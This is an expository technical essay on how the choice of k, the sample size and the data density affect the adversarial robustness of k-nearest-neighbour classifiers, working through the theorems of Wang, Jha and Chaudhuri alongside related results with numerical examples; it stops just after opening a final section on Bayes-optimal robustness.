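# How k, sample size and data density govern the adversarial robustness of k-nearest-neighbour classifiers

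## Nearest-neighbour voting and how its robustness is measured

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier stores labelled examples, called training points. To label a new input, it finds the k training points closest to that input and assigns the label that most of them have. Fix and Hodges began the theoretical study of the method in 1951, and it remains one of the simplest in machine learning.

Adversarial robustness, a newer concern, is a classifier's ability to keep its answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. A classifier without it might, for instance, cause an autonomous car to mistake a defaced stop sign for a yield sign. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) uses k-NN as a test case because it was unclear whether such failures come from the data themselves or from having too little data, and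 much of that question can be answered mathematically for k-NN.

Suppose five training points lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. The first two have label 1 and the other three have label 0. For a new input at 2.4, the nearest training point is the one at 2, so the rule with k = 1 (1-NN, which copies the nearest point's label) predicts 1. With k = 3, the points at 1, 2 and 3 vote, and label 1 wins by two votes to one. With k = 5, every training point votes, so the prediction is 0 everywhere on the line. Most of the theory considers only two labels, in which case an odd k rules out ties.

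To evaluate such a rule, one usually assumes that a fixed but unknown probability distribution generates n training points independently, each with d coordinates and a label. For an input at x, eta(x) is the probability that the label is 1. If eta(x) is 0 or 1, the input determines the label, but if it lies strictly between, two identical inputs can have different labels, which is what label noise means here. Such noise can occur even when annotators make no mistakes. In one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, the task is to predict from seven physical measurements whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, is older than 10.5 years, and two animals with the same measurements can easily differ in age.

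The Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate possible, predicts 1 exactly where eta(x) is at least 1/2, and needs no training data if eta is known. Its probability of error at x is the smaller of eta(x) and 1 - eta(x), and the mean of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes error, R. No classifier can have an error below R, however much data it is trained on. A k-NN classifier does not have access to eta, so it estimates eta(x) by the share of 1s among the labels of the k training points nearest to x.

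### The attacker and the robustness radius

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of classifier, its parameters (including k) and the whole training set, but cannot add, remove or relabel training points. The attacker can only move a test input x to another point at distance at most r, the attack radius, and succeeds if the classifier labels the new point differently from x. Wang and colleagues use Euclidean distance, while other work uses different measures. For example, *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) uses the largest change in any single coordinate, which is common in research on adversarial examples.

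The robustness radius of a classifier at x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. In the example on the line, the 1-NN label changes at 2.5, halfway between the points at 2 and 3, so the robustness radius at 2.4 is only 0.1. The 3-NN label stays 1 until 3.5, where the point at 6 replaces the point at 1 among the three nearest, so the radius at 2.4 is 1.1. The 5-NN rule assigns every point the same label, which makes its radius infinite but also makes it useless as a classifier.

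The last case explains why the definitions go on from there. One might demand a minimum robustness radius at every conceivable input, but as Wang and colleagues point out, only a constant classifier could meet that demand, since any other one has to change its label somewhere. They look instead at inputs that actually occur. Robustness over a distribution is the share of inputs, drawn from the data distribution, at which the robustness radius is at least r. Constant rules still get full marks on this measure, so a further condition comes in, and the result is called astuteness:

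astuteness at r = the probability that a random test example gets its correct label and that the robustness radius at that example is at least r.

At r = 0, astuteness equals accuracy, and it can only fall as r grows. It falls even for the Bayes-optimal classifier, because the attacker can move any input within r of a point where eta crosses 1/2 across the decision boundary. The most accurate classifier is therefore not necessarily the most astute.

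Astuteness is harder to measure in practice than accuracy because it depends on every point within r of each test example, and these points cannot all be tested. Wang and colleagues ran standard attacks and counted how often the classifier still answered correctly. This count is an upper bound on astuteness, because a weak attack can miss a damaging point. For 1-NN, the exact value can be computed. Each training point has a region of inputs that lie closer to it than to any other training point, and the robustness radius at x is the distance from x to the nearest region with a different label. The experiments in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* use an optimal attack that finds the closest point in such a region, and plot accuracy and astuteness as separate curves against the number of training points.

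### Why accuracy and astuteness come apart

In a 2017 talk also titled *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Chaudhuri gave a simple example in which 70 per cent of the labels are 1 and 30 per cent are 0 at every location, so eta(x) = 0.7 throughout. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts 1 everywhere and is right 70 per cent of the time. Because its prediction never changes, its astuteness is also 70 per cent at every attack radius.

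For 1-NN on the same data, the test label and the copied label are two independent draws, so they agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. This accuracy of 58 per cent is lower than the earlier 70 per cent. An attacker can move the input exactly onto any training point within distance r, and 1-NN then returns that point's label, so the attack is certain to succeed if both labels occur within r. With ten training points in reach, the chance that all ten carry the same label is below 3 per cent. As the sample grows, more training points fall within reach, and the astuteness of 1-NN goes to zero for every r above zero, while its accuracy stays at 58 per cent.

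Accuracy and astuteness diverge because they count errors differently. A training point labelled 0 makes the prediction wrong only in a small region around it, and that region shrinks as training points become denser. Accuracy drops only by the share of test inputs that land in this region, while astuteness counts every input within a fixed distance r of it as an error.

### Three causes of fragility

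Wang and colleagues separate three reasons why a classifier may be fragile. The first is distributional, meaning that even with unlimited training data, the method converges to a classifier that gives a different label to points close to typical inputs. They define distributional robustness as the limit, as n grows, of the expected robustness at radius r over random training sets. The second is the finite sample. Finite-sample robustness is robustness at a given n, usually stated as a bound that holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. The third is the algorithm, since two methods trained on the same data can differ in robustness.

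This distinction follows the split of prediction error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain however much data a method had, and variance is the error that comes from the particular training set drawn. Distributional fragility corresponds to bias, and finite-sample fragility to variance. As with bias and variance, the distinction helps in deciding whether to collect more data. More data helps when the fragility is finite-sample, but it does harm in the 70/30 example.

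The analogy is loose, because Wang and colleagues do not break robustness into terms that add up, as squared error breaks into squared bias, variance and noise. Their distributional term also depends on the method, since they take the limit of unlimited data for one training procedure at a time. On the same 70/30 data, Chaudhuri gives a distributional robustness of 0 for plain 1-NN and 1 for a modified 1-NN that first discards training points until the remaining ones with different labels lie far apart. The noise in these data is harmless to a method that averages or filters it. "Distributional" robustness is therefore best read as the robustness that a given method has with unlimited data.

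### What was known about accuracy

Statisticians studied the accuracy of nearest-neighbour rules long before anyone studied their robustness to attack. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, showed that as the sample grows, the error of 1-NN tends to the mean of 2 eta(x)(1 - eta(x)) over all inputs. They also showed that this mean is at most 2R(1 - R), where R is the Bayes error, so the limiting error of 1-NN is at most twice the Bayes error.

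With enough data, the nearest neighbour of x lies so close that its label behaves like a second draw with the same probability eta(x), and two such draws disagree with probability 2 eta(x)(1 - eta(x)). If m(x) is the smaller of eta(x) and 1 - eta(x), this probability equals 2m(x)(1 - m(x)), and the mean of m(x) is R. The function m(1 - m) is concave (its graph bends downwards), and the average of a concave function is never more than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so the mean disagreement is at most 2R(1 - R). Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a density and that both the density and eta are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981) explains in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* that Stone's 1977 work implies the same result for every distribution, and adds a short proof of his own.

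The second half of the result is an inequality, but the 2018 robustness paper states it as an equality, giving the limiting accuracy of 1-NN as 1 - 2R(1 - R). This is correct when m(x) is the same everywhere, as in the 70/30 example, where both expressions give an error of 0.42. It is wrong when the noise varies. If half of the inputs have eta(x) = 0.7 and the other half have eta(x) = 1, then R is 0.15 and the bound on the error is 0.255, but the true limiting error is 0.21. The mistake does not affect the paper's argument, which contrasts decent accuracy with absent robustness, because the correct accuracy is at least as high as the printed one.

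Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), show that for every fixed odd k the error tends to a limit as the sample grows, whatever the distribution, and that this limit never rises as k goes from 1 to 3 to 5 and beyond. On the 70/30 data, their formula gives limiting errors of 0.42 for one neighbour, 0.386 for three and 0.365 for five, and the limit approaches the Bayes error of 0.30 as k increases. Devroye, in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, bounded the limiting error for odd k from 5 upwards by a multiple of the Bayes error that depends only on k. At k = 101, the bound is about 4 per cent above the Bayes error. A well-chosen fixed k is therefore adequate for accuracy, but a fixed k loses all its robustness where labels are noisy.

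To reach the Bayes error itself, k has to grow. Stone proved in 1977 that the error of k-NN converges to R for every distribution on Euclidean space if k tends to infinity while k/n tends to zero. A growing k averages out the noise in the labels, and a shrinking k/n keeps the voters close enough to the input for their labels to be relevant. Devroye and colleagues recall that the result stunned the field, since nobody had shown before that any rule could reach the Bayes error without assumptions about the data.

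Such a theorem cannot give a rate of convergence. Devroye and colleagues prove that for any classification rule and any sample size n, there is a distribution without label noise on which the rule's expected error is as close to 1/2 as one likes. One can build such a distribution by spreading the inputs over a vast number of separate positions and fixing the label of each by a coin toss, so that no rule can do better than chance at positions absent from the training set. A useful rate therefore has to depend on the distribution.

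Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, expressed this dependence in a form that the later robustness proofs use. The k nearest neighbours of x fill a ball that holds about k/n of the data distribution, whatever its radius, and the average of their k labels fluctuates by about 1/√k. So they define the effective interior of class 1 as the set of inputs x where eta(x) is above 1/2 and the average of eta is at least 1/2 + Delta in every ball around x up to the one with mass p, with p roughly k/n and Delta roughly 1/√k. The effective interior of class 0 is defined similarly, and the effective boundary is everything outside the two. With high probability, the share of inputs on which k-NN disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier is at most the mass of the effective boundary plus a small term.

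Raising k shrinks the fluctuation, which brings more inputs into the interiors, but it also widens the ball, which may then reach into the other class's region. If eta changes smoothly, the two effects balance when k grows as some power of n. For two-dimensional data, if eta has bounded slope and the density stays above some positive floor, k should grow like √n. Erratic behaviour of eta far from where it crosses 1/2 does no harm, because the vote there is safe anyway.

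Chaudhuri and Dasgupta fix a single input x before considering the random training set. For an x in the interior, the vote can go wrong only if the neighbours lie unusually far away or if the average of their labels differs from its expected value by Delta or more. The probability of the second event is at most 2 exp(-2k Delta²), or about 0.0006 on the 70/30 data with k = 101. This bound does not directly cover an attacker who reads the training set first and then looks for a bad point anywhere within r.

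The total size of the regions where a classifier is wrong does not determine how vulnerable it is to an adversary. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 1, and that a classifier is wrong only inside 100 discs of radius 0.001, one at the centre of each cell of a ten-by-ten grid. The discs cover about 0.03 per cent of the square, so they barely reduce accuracy. But every input is within 0.071 of the centre of a disc, so the astuteness at r = 0.1 is zero. The accuracy theorems do not establish whether the errors of a k-NN vote are scattered in this way, so a vote that is right at almost every point may still be wrong somewhere within r of almost every point.

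## Why a fixed k loses all robustness as data grow

If k stays fixed while the sample grows, and the labels are noisy, the errors of a k-NN vote do scatter in this way. Wang and colleagues prove it in their Theorem 3.1, which concerns a single input x in a region where data occur. It has three conditions:

- near x, the inputs have a probability density, so no single position carries a share of the data by itself;
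- eta is continuous near x;
- eta(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

For any fixed k, the robustness radius of the k-NN classifier at x then tends to 0 in probability as n grows. This means that for any attack radius r > 0, the probability that every point within r of x gets the same label as x goes to 0.

The conclusion holds for any amount of noise above zero and any fixed k, however large. If the conditions hold at almost every input, expected robustness at any r above zero also tends to zero, and so does astuteness, which can never exceed robustness. For fixed k, accuracy still converges to the nonzero limits given earlier.

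Even an input whose label is certain can lose its robustness. Suppose that eta(x) = 1 but a noisy region begins at a distance of r/2 from x. With enough data, the classifier predicts each label at some points just inside that region, so an attacker can change the prediction by moving x to a point with the other label.

### The proof

The proof replaces the attacker's search with many separate votes near x. If eta(x) = 0.8, for example, then by continuity eta stays between 0.7 and 0.9 in some ball around x of radius at most r. Because the inputs have a density, for any m this ball contains m smaller disjoint balls, each with positive probability under the data distribution. These m balls stay fixed as n grows. The expected number of training points in each is proportional to n, so the probability that all m balls hold at least k training points approaches 1.

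The k training points nearest the centre of each small ball all lie inside that ball, since every point outside is farther from the centre. The balls do not overlap, so no training point votes at two centres. Given the positions of the training points, their labels are independent draws, so the m votes are independent too.

At each centre, the k votes are unanimous for label 1 with probability at least 0.7^k, and unanimous for label 0 with probability at least 0.1^k. The second bound may be tiny, but it does not change with n or m. When m is large enough, one centre will therefore almost certainly get k votes for 1 and another k votes for 0. Both centres lie within r of x, so whatever label the classifier gives x, it gives one of them the opposite label.

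With a fixed k, each vote's chance of error stays constant as the data grow, while the number of votes within the attacker's reach keeps increasing.

### What a larger fixed k buys

How large m has to be depends heavily on k. Suppose that eta is 0.8 throughout the neighbourhood of x, so that 20 per cent of the training labels there are wrong, meaning that they differ from the Bayes-optimal prediction. If q is the probability that the vote at one centre goes wrong, all m votes avoid the error with probability (1 - q)^m. To push this below 1 per cent, m has to be at least ln(0.01)/ln(1 - q). (The 1 per cent covers this step only. The requirement that every ball hold k training points has its own chance of failing, which more data can make as small as one likes.)

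For a unanimous wrong vote, as in the proof, q is 0.2^k. But unanimity is only a convenience, because a wrong majority changes the label just as well and is far more common:

| k | Balls for a unanimous wrong vote | Chance of a wrong majority in one ball | Balls for a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 20% | 21 |
| 3 | 574 | 10.4% | 42 |
| 5 | 14,389 | 5.8% | 78 |
| 11 | about 225 million | 1.2% | 393 |

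The chance that no centre gets a vote for the correct label is negligible in every row. Each ball has to hold k training points, so the counts in the last column imply at least 21, 126, 390 and 4,323 training points within r of x. The argument needs this many points, but the classifier may fail with fewer, because the attacker is not confined to the centres of disjoint balls and overlapping neighbourhoods offer many more votes to choose from.

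A larger fixed k therefore delays the collapse, sometimes for very long, but does not prevent it. With 20 per cent wrong labels and k = 101, a wrong majority has a probability of about 8 in a trillion, and the argument requires some 550 billion balls, so the theorem is no reason to distrust 101 neighbours on 10,000 training points at this noise level. The delay shrinks as the noise increases. With 1 per cent wrong labels, even k = 1 requires 459 balls and k = 3 about 15,500, while with 30 per cent, k = 101 requires only about 356,000. For large k at 20 per cent noise, each additional neighbour multiplies the count by roughly 1.25. Because of this exponential growth, a k that rises with the logarithm of n can prevent the collapse, as later results make precise.

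### Rules that reproduce every training label

For k = 1, a shorter argument works, and it also covers many other methods. A classifier interpolates if it returns the recorded label at every training point, even when that label is wrong, and 1-NN does this by construction. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) proves a theorem about interpolating classifiers on a bounded region where the data have positive density and every location has some label noise. For any fixed distance, however small, the probability that every point in the region has an error within that distance approaches 1 as the sample grows. An error here is a point where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one.

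The proof covers the region with finitely many small balls and lets the sample grow until each ball contains a wrongly labelled training point. The theorem is about interpolating classifiers whose accuracy converges to the Bayes-optimal level, but the argument uses only their fit to the training labels, so it also holds for 1-NN. The conclusion is stronger than that of Theorem 3.1 because it applies to all points of the region at once. However, the argument does not apply to 3-NN or 5-NN, where the neighbours can outvote a wrong label even at its own position.

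The same paper also describes a weighted nearest-neighbour rule which shows that a growing k helps against an attacker only if no single neighbour can dominate the vote. Each of the k neighbours votes with a weight that rises without limit as its distance from the input goes to zero, for instance one over a power of the distance. With a suitable growing k, the rule estimates a smooth eta at the best possible rate. But very close to a training point, that point's weight exceeds the combined weight of the others, so the rule interpolates the training data and has errors near every input.

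*Fit without fear* (2021) compares interpolating classifiers to raisin bread. The raisins are small regions around wrongly labelled training points where the classifier is wrong. They occur throughout the space, but their total volume goes to zero as the sample grows. This describes the weighted rule better than 1-NN. If 20 per cent of labels are wrong in every region, the training point nearest to any given location has the wrong label with probability 0.2 at every sample size, so 1-NN remains wrong in about a fifth of the space.

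### How fast the radius shrinks for 1-NN

Suppose n training points are placed uniformly at random in a square of side 1, and each has the wrong label with probability 0.2. Away from the edges, each point has probability 0.2πs² of being both mislabelled and within a distance s of a given input, so the probability that no wrong label lies within s is (1 - 0.2πs²)^n. *Distance Distributions in Finite Uniformly Random Networks* (2008) uses the same method to derive the distance to the first, second or any later neighbour in any number of dimensions. In the square, the mean distance to the nearest wrong label is about 1/(2√(0.2n)), which is 0.035 at n = 1,000 and 0.0035 at n = 100,000.

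At n = 1,000, the disc within reach of an attacker with r = 0.05 contains 1.6 wrong labels on average, and about 21 per cent of such discs contain none. At n = 10,000, the average is 16, and the chance that a disc contains none is about one in seven million.

An attacker can change the prediction before reaching a training point with a different label. Suppose the nearest training point to x has the correct label and lies at distance a, while the nearest point with a different label lies at distance b. Moving x by t leaves the differently labelled point at least b - t away and the correctly labelled one at most a + t away. The prediction therefore cannot change before t reaches (b - a)/2, and moving straight towards the differently labelled point changes it by the time t reaches b. In the square, a and b both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the robustness radius typically shrinks at the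 same rate.

Local density has the same effect as sample size, because only training points near x matter. If one part of the square is a hundred times as dense as another and equally noisy, the nearest wrong label there is about ten times as close. With k fixed, inputs in the densest regions lose robustness first, even though the classifier has the most information there.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, find the same scale for regression with Gaussian noise in the training values. They study methods that fit every training value exactly or to within a small constant, and measure the squared error under the worst move of the input by up to r. Even the best such method's error can tend to zero only if r shrinks faster than n^(-1/d), roughly the spacing between neighbouring training points. Once r exceeds this spacing by a logarithmic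 factor, the error grows without limit as n increases, because more noisy values come within reach and the largest of them keeps rising. Always predicting zero then gives a smaller error.

Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size, and it appears in their simulations with a single input variable. Under attacks of radius 0.1, the median loss of a method that interpolates through distance weights, much like the weighted rule above, rose from 1.233 with 80 training points to 2.246 with 300. The median loss of the corresponding method without interpolation fell from 0.191 to 0.121. Peng and Yang also tested 1-NN regression, which copies the nearest training value. In another of their three settings, with 80 training points, its loss was already 0.534 without an attack and rose to 0.959 under attacks of radius 0.05, compared with 0.072 and 0.158 for the non-interpolating method.

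### In high dimensions the limit is far away

The spacing n^(-1/d) shrinks very slowly when d is large. Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti (2003), in *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution*, study neighbour distances for uniformly distributed random points in any number of dimensions. If d = 100 and edge effects are ignored, a hundredfold increase in data multiplies the distance to the nearest wrong label by 100^(-1/100), a reduction of about 4.5 per cent. Halving the distance would require about 10^30 times as much data.

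Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, calculate how many training points, n, guarantee that an interpolating classifier is vulnerable to adversarial attack. They assume that each training label is flipped with a fixed probability, the noise rate. Let N be the number of balls of half the attack radius needed to cover the region of possible inputs. If n is at least (8N/noise rate) × ln(2N/δ), then with probability 1 - δ at least a quarter of inputs have a misclassified point within the attack radius.

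In the unit square, with 20 per cent label noise, δ = 0.01 and an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, N is 100 and the guarantee requires about 40,000 training points. This number is conservative because the guarantee must hold for every interpolating classifier. For 1-NN, with only 1,000 training points, a typical input already has eight mislabelled points within the attacker's reach.

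For MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that an attack of 0.2 per pixel would require more than 10^784 images. A closer count of the covering cubes gives an N of about 10^548, which is also unattainable. Yet earlier experiments with neural networks on 50,000 MNIST images found that wrong labels make the networks much more vulnerable to attack. In a sample of that size, the wrongly labelled images cannot fill the space of images, so Paleka and Sanyal look to the structure of the data and the kind of function networks tend to learn for an explanation.

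No better bound is possible in general. For inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, a classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy training labels and still resist attacks of radius below 1/4 at almost all inputs. It does this by confining each wrong label to a tiny region around its training point.

1-NN can be fragile on high-dimensional samples of ordinary size because all its neighbours are almost equally far away. In 100 dimensions with 20 per cent label noise, the nearest wrong label is typically only about 1.6 per cent farther from x than the nearest training point of any kind, because 5^(1/100) is 1.016. Directions from x to different training points are also nearly perpendicular, so moving towards the wrong point hardly changes the distance to the others. Moving about 2 per cent of the way may then be enough to change the label. Theorem 3.1 describes a different cause,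 in which wrong labels close in on x as the sample grows. No real sample comes near that limit when the data are spread evenly across 100 or more dimensions, though data close to a surface of much lower dimension would approach it sooner.

### Where the labels have no noise

Theorem 3.1 does not cover inputs where eta is 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues show in Theorem A.2 that a fixed k, even k = 1, is robust at those inputs.

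The theorem uses the probability radius, the radius a ball around a point needs to hold a given share p of the data distribution. Take an input x and an attack radius r, and draw such a ball around every point to which the attacker could move x. If eta equals 1 throughout all these balls and each contains at least k training points, then the k nearest neighbours of every point within r of x all have label 1, so the attacker cannot change the prediction. The same holds with 0 in place of 1.

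The remaining step is to find how large n must be for every ball to contain at least k training points. A ball contains np training points on average, so n has to exceed k/p by some margin. There are infinitely many balls, but in d dimensions they can pick out at most about n^(d+1) different subsets of n points. Controlling that many cases at once adds a term proportional to d log n, so the sample size has to be of order (k + d log n)/p. This order of growth is reliable, but the explicit constant in the paper's Corollary A.3 cannot be right for large k, because it would allow n to be smaller than k, and then no ball could contain k training points.

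Without noise, the effect of k is reversed, because a larger k adds no protection over k = 1 and requires more data to fill each ball. More data now helps, because a larger n allows a smaller p. This shrinks the balls and extends the guarantee to inputs closer to the other class, as long as the attacker cannot move them across the class boundary.

Researchers disagree about how often real data meet this condition. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) objects that the collapse of 1-NN depends on overlapping classes, whereas standard tests use attacks so small that every point within reach of a training example has the same label as that example. This reasonably describes clear photographs of different objects, but not the abalone data, and it doesn't account for labelling errors.

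The difference between no noise and very little noise is also less sharp on a finite sample than in the two theorems. If one label in 10,000 is wrong, Theorem 3.1 applies and the robustness radius goes to zero as the sample grows, but a training set of 1,000 points has a 90 per cent chance of containing no wrong label.

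## The first guarantee for growing k, and what it promises

When labels are noisy, increasing k with the sample size makes each vote more reliable. If k grows fast enough, the votes at all points within an attacker's reach can be correct at once. Wang and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.3 for inputs in what they call the r-robust strict interior.

### The r-robust strict interior

Suppose the Bayes-optimal classifier labels an input x as 1, and an attacker can move x to any point x' less than r away. The k training points that vote on the label of x' lie roughly in the ball around x' that holds a share p = k/n of the data distribution. The input x belongs to the strict interior of class 1 if, for every x' the attacker can choose, eta is above 1/2 + Delta everywhere in that ball. The strict interior of class 0 is defined the same way, but with eta below 1/2 - Delta. The definition includes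 the margin Delta because labels are random, and a wrong majority is more likely to occur by chance when eta is closer to 1/2.

Suppose that the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that eta(x) = x, so label 1 becomes steadily more likely from left to right. Let r = 0.1, p = 0.1 and Delta = 0.05. From x = 0.7, the attacker can move almost to 0.6. The ball around 0.6 that holds a tenth of the data runs from 0.55 to 0.65, so eta is above 0.55 for every voter, and 0.7 is the leftmost input in the interior of class 1. By symmetry, the interior of class 0 runs from 0 to 0.3, so the two interiors together contain 60 per cent of the inputs.

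This definition derives from Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's effective interior, which is larger for two reasons. It assumes no attacker, and it requires only the average of eta over each ball to meet the margin, whereas here eta must meet it at every point. A tiny patch where eta dips below 1/2 barely changes the average, but it removes every input within reach of the patch from the strict interior.

Setting p and Delta to zero gives the corresponding region for the Bayes-optimal classifier. The balls shrink to points, and all that remains is the requirement that eta stay on one side of 1/2 within r of x. Theorem 3.2 states that the Bayes-optimal classifier has a robustness radius of at least r at these inputs, and gives its astuteness as the probability that a random test example falls in the region and has the label that the classifier predicts there. On the line, the region consists of the inputs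 up to 0.4 and from 0.6, which is 80 per cent of them. The astuteness is 0.64, compared with an accuracy of 0.75. (The formula gives too low a value where eta touches 1/2 without falling below it. If eta is 1/2 everywhere, the classifier always predicts 1 and has an astuteness of 1/2, but the formula gives zero.)

The definition also refers to eta at points where no data occur, such as the gap between two clusters. The data distribution does not determine eta there, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) point out in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* that it also leaves the Bayes-optimal classifier undefined. This matters little for k-NN because all the voters are training points, so it is enough to check eta where data occur.

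### What Theorem 3.3 guarantees

The theorem has two conditions, one on k and one on p. For a chosen margin Delta and a small probability δ, there are constants C1 and C2 such that the conditions are

k ≥ C1 √(dn log n + n log(1/δ)) / Delta

p ≥ (k/n) × (1 + C2 √((d log n + log(1/δ))/k)).

If both conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 - 3δ over the training set, the k-NN classifier has a robustness radius of at least r at every input in the two strict interiors. The second condition makes p slightly larger than k/n, because a ball that holds exactly k/n of the distribution may by chance contain fewer than k training points.

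A companion result gives a lower bound on astuteness, which is again the probability that a test example falls in an interior and has that interior's label. For the interiors computed above on the line, the bound is 0.51.

Delta can tend to zero as n grows. If it does so more slowly than √(d log n / n), then k/n and p can tend to zero too, and the strict interiors expand. Given some continuity of eta, they approach the region where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust by Theorem 3.2. On the line, k-NN would in the limit be robust at nearly 80 per cent of inputs and have an astuteness near 0.64.

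### Why the attacker finds no unlucky ball

An attacker who has read the training set can search infinitely many points within r of x, but only a finite number of different votes exist. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (Jiang, 2017) gives a clear version of this argument for k-NN regression, which predicts the average value of the k nearest training points. The perpendicular bisectors between all pairs of training points divide the space into pieces. Within each piece, the order of the training points by distance never changes, so the same k points vote throughout. The number of pieces is at most a power of n, with an exponent that depends on the dimension.

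The positions of the training points determine which groups of k can vote, and given the positions, the labels are independent draws. If every voter in a group has an eta of at least 1/2 + Delta, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a wrong majority by exp(-2k Delta²). With M possible groups, the probability that at least one has a wrong majority is at most M exp(-2k Delta²). Since M is only a power of n, a k proportional to log n can make this bound small.

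The numbers for n = 10,000 and Delta = 0.1 show what protection against an attacker costs. Suppose the chance of failure should be at most 1 per cent:

- For one input fixed in advance, 231 neighbours are enough.
- For all inputs on a line, 691 are enough. The k nearest points on a line are always consecutive, so there are fewer than 10,000 groups.
- For all inputs in the plane, about 1,970 are enough. Some 50 million bisectors divide the plane into at most 1.25 × 10^15 pieces, and the logarithm of that number is still only about 35.

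The same calculation applies to two earlier cases. With 20 per cent wrong labels, 10,000 training points on a line and k = 101, the chance that even one vote goes wrong is at most about 1 in 8,000, so the collapse under a fixed k would indeed need a much larger sample. On the 70/30 data, where eta is 0.7 everywhere, 10,000 training points in the plane and k = 493 give at least a 99 per cent chance that the classifier predicts label 1 at every location. Its astuteness is then 70 per cent at every attack radius.

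Wang and colleagues count balls instead of groups of neighbours, using the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a family of sets is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every subset. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because they can pick out both of two points, either one alone or neither, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. A family with VC dimension v can pick out at most about n^v different subsets of n points. For intervals and 10,000 points, that is about 50 million of the 2^10,000 possible subsets. Balls in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, which gives the n^(d+1) subsets in the noise-free case.

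Because the balls pick out so few subsets, sample frequencies are close to their expected values in all balls at once, with high probability. The proof uses this property, called uniform convergence, to establish three facts for every x'. First, the k nearest training points lie inside the ball of mass p around x'. Second, the smallest ball around x' that contains them has a mass not much below k/n. Third, the proportion of training points that both lie in this smallest ball and have label 1 is close to its expected value. If x is in the strict interior of class 1, the expected share of 1s among the voters is above 1/2 + Delta wherever the attacker moves x, so label 1 wins every vote as long as the total deviation stays below Delta.

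### How many neighbours the condition requires

The condition on k is severe. If we ignore its constant and the δ term, k must be at least √(dn log n)/Delta. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, the square root is about 429, so with a margin Delta of 0.1, k must be at least about 4,290.

Since p is at least k/n, every ball in the definition of the interiors then holds at least 43 per cent of the data. For both classes to have an interior, eta must be above 0.6 throughout one region with 43 per cent of the data and below 0.4 throughout another with the same share, which leaves at most 14 per cent elsewhere. Few noisy problems meet this condition, and a class that accounts for a third of the data can hardly have an interior. The balls are also especially wide where the data are sparse.

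For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, √(dn log n) is about 22,750. Delta is always below 1/2, because eta cannot exceed 1, so k would have to be more than 45,500, or 76 per cent of the training set. The theorem covers two labels and MNIST has ten digits, so this only illustrates the scale. Two separate regions cannot both contain 76 per cent of the data, so at most one class could have an interior, however clean the labels are.

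The true constants make the condition even harder to meet. The appendix gives part of it explicitly, and for d = 2, n = 10,000, Delta = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 that part alone requires a k of more than 49,000, nearly five times the number of training points. With the other values unchanged, n must exceed 300,000 before any k up to n satisfies it. Constants of this kind come from worst-case inequalities and are a poor guide to how k-NN behaves in practice, but they mean that the theorem guarantees nothing for most datasets on which people use the method.

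The example on the line shows how slowly the guarantee improves. The interior of class 1 begins at 0.6 + Delta + p/2. Ignoring constants, the condition on k requires the product of p and Delta to be at least √(log n / n), so a smaller margin requires larger balls. For n = 10,000, the best compromise uses about 2,460 neighbours, and the guarantee covers 31 per cent of the inputs. With a million training points and 86,000 neighbours, it covers 63 per cent, compared with a limit of 80 per cent.

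The proof works under a weaker condition on k than the theorem states. Its last step needs the deviation in the count of 1s to be below Delta × k/n. The deviation is of order √(k/n) × √(d log n / n), so k must be at least of order d log n / Delta². The appendix instead applies to k/n the lower bound that is needed only for √(k/n). Since k/n is below 1, it is smaller than its square root, which makes the appendix's condition stricter. The theorem is therefore correct, but its factor of √n is unnecessary. For d = 2, n = 10,000 and Delta = 0.1, the weaker condition gives about 1,840 with constants set aside, close to the 1,970 from the direct count.

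This saving does not help when d is large. Either version of the condition can be met with a k no larger than n only if Delta is at least √(d log n / n), which is 0.38 for MNIST's 784 dimensions and 60,000 points. Counting the pieces between the bisectors directly, with all constants included, gives a similar result. For the same dimension and sample size, both classes can have an interior only if fewer than about 5 per cent of the labels in each are wrong.

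Wang and colleagues call a k of order √(dn log n) too high to use in practice, because it increases running time and requires even larger samples, so they turn to a modified 1-NN. They left open whether k has to be that large. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved that k growing faster than log n is both necessary and sufficient, though for a different definition of success.

The results needed to justify a smaller k were already available by then. Jiang had shown that once k exceeds a multiple of log n, the k-NN average is close to the true function at all inputs simultaneously. One part of the error depends on how much the function varies within the reach of the neighbours, and another, of order √(d log n / k), comes from noise. Jiang also cites asymptotic results on uniform convergence that go back to Devroye in 1978. If an estimate of eta is accurate everywhere within r of x, it gives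 the Bayes-optimal label throughout that region, provided that eta stays far enough from 1/2. But this work was about regression, not attacks.

### Only as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier

Even with the best possible k, Theorem 3.3 guarantees robustness only where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust, and that can be nowhere.

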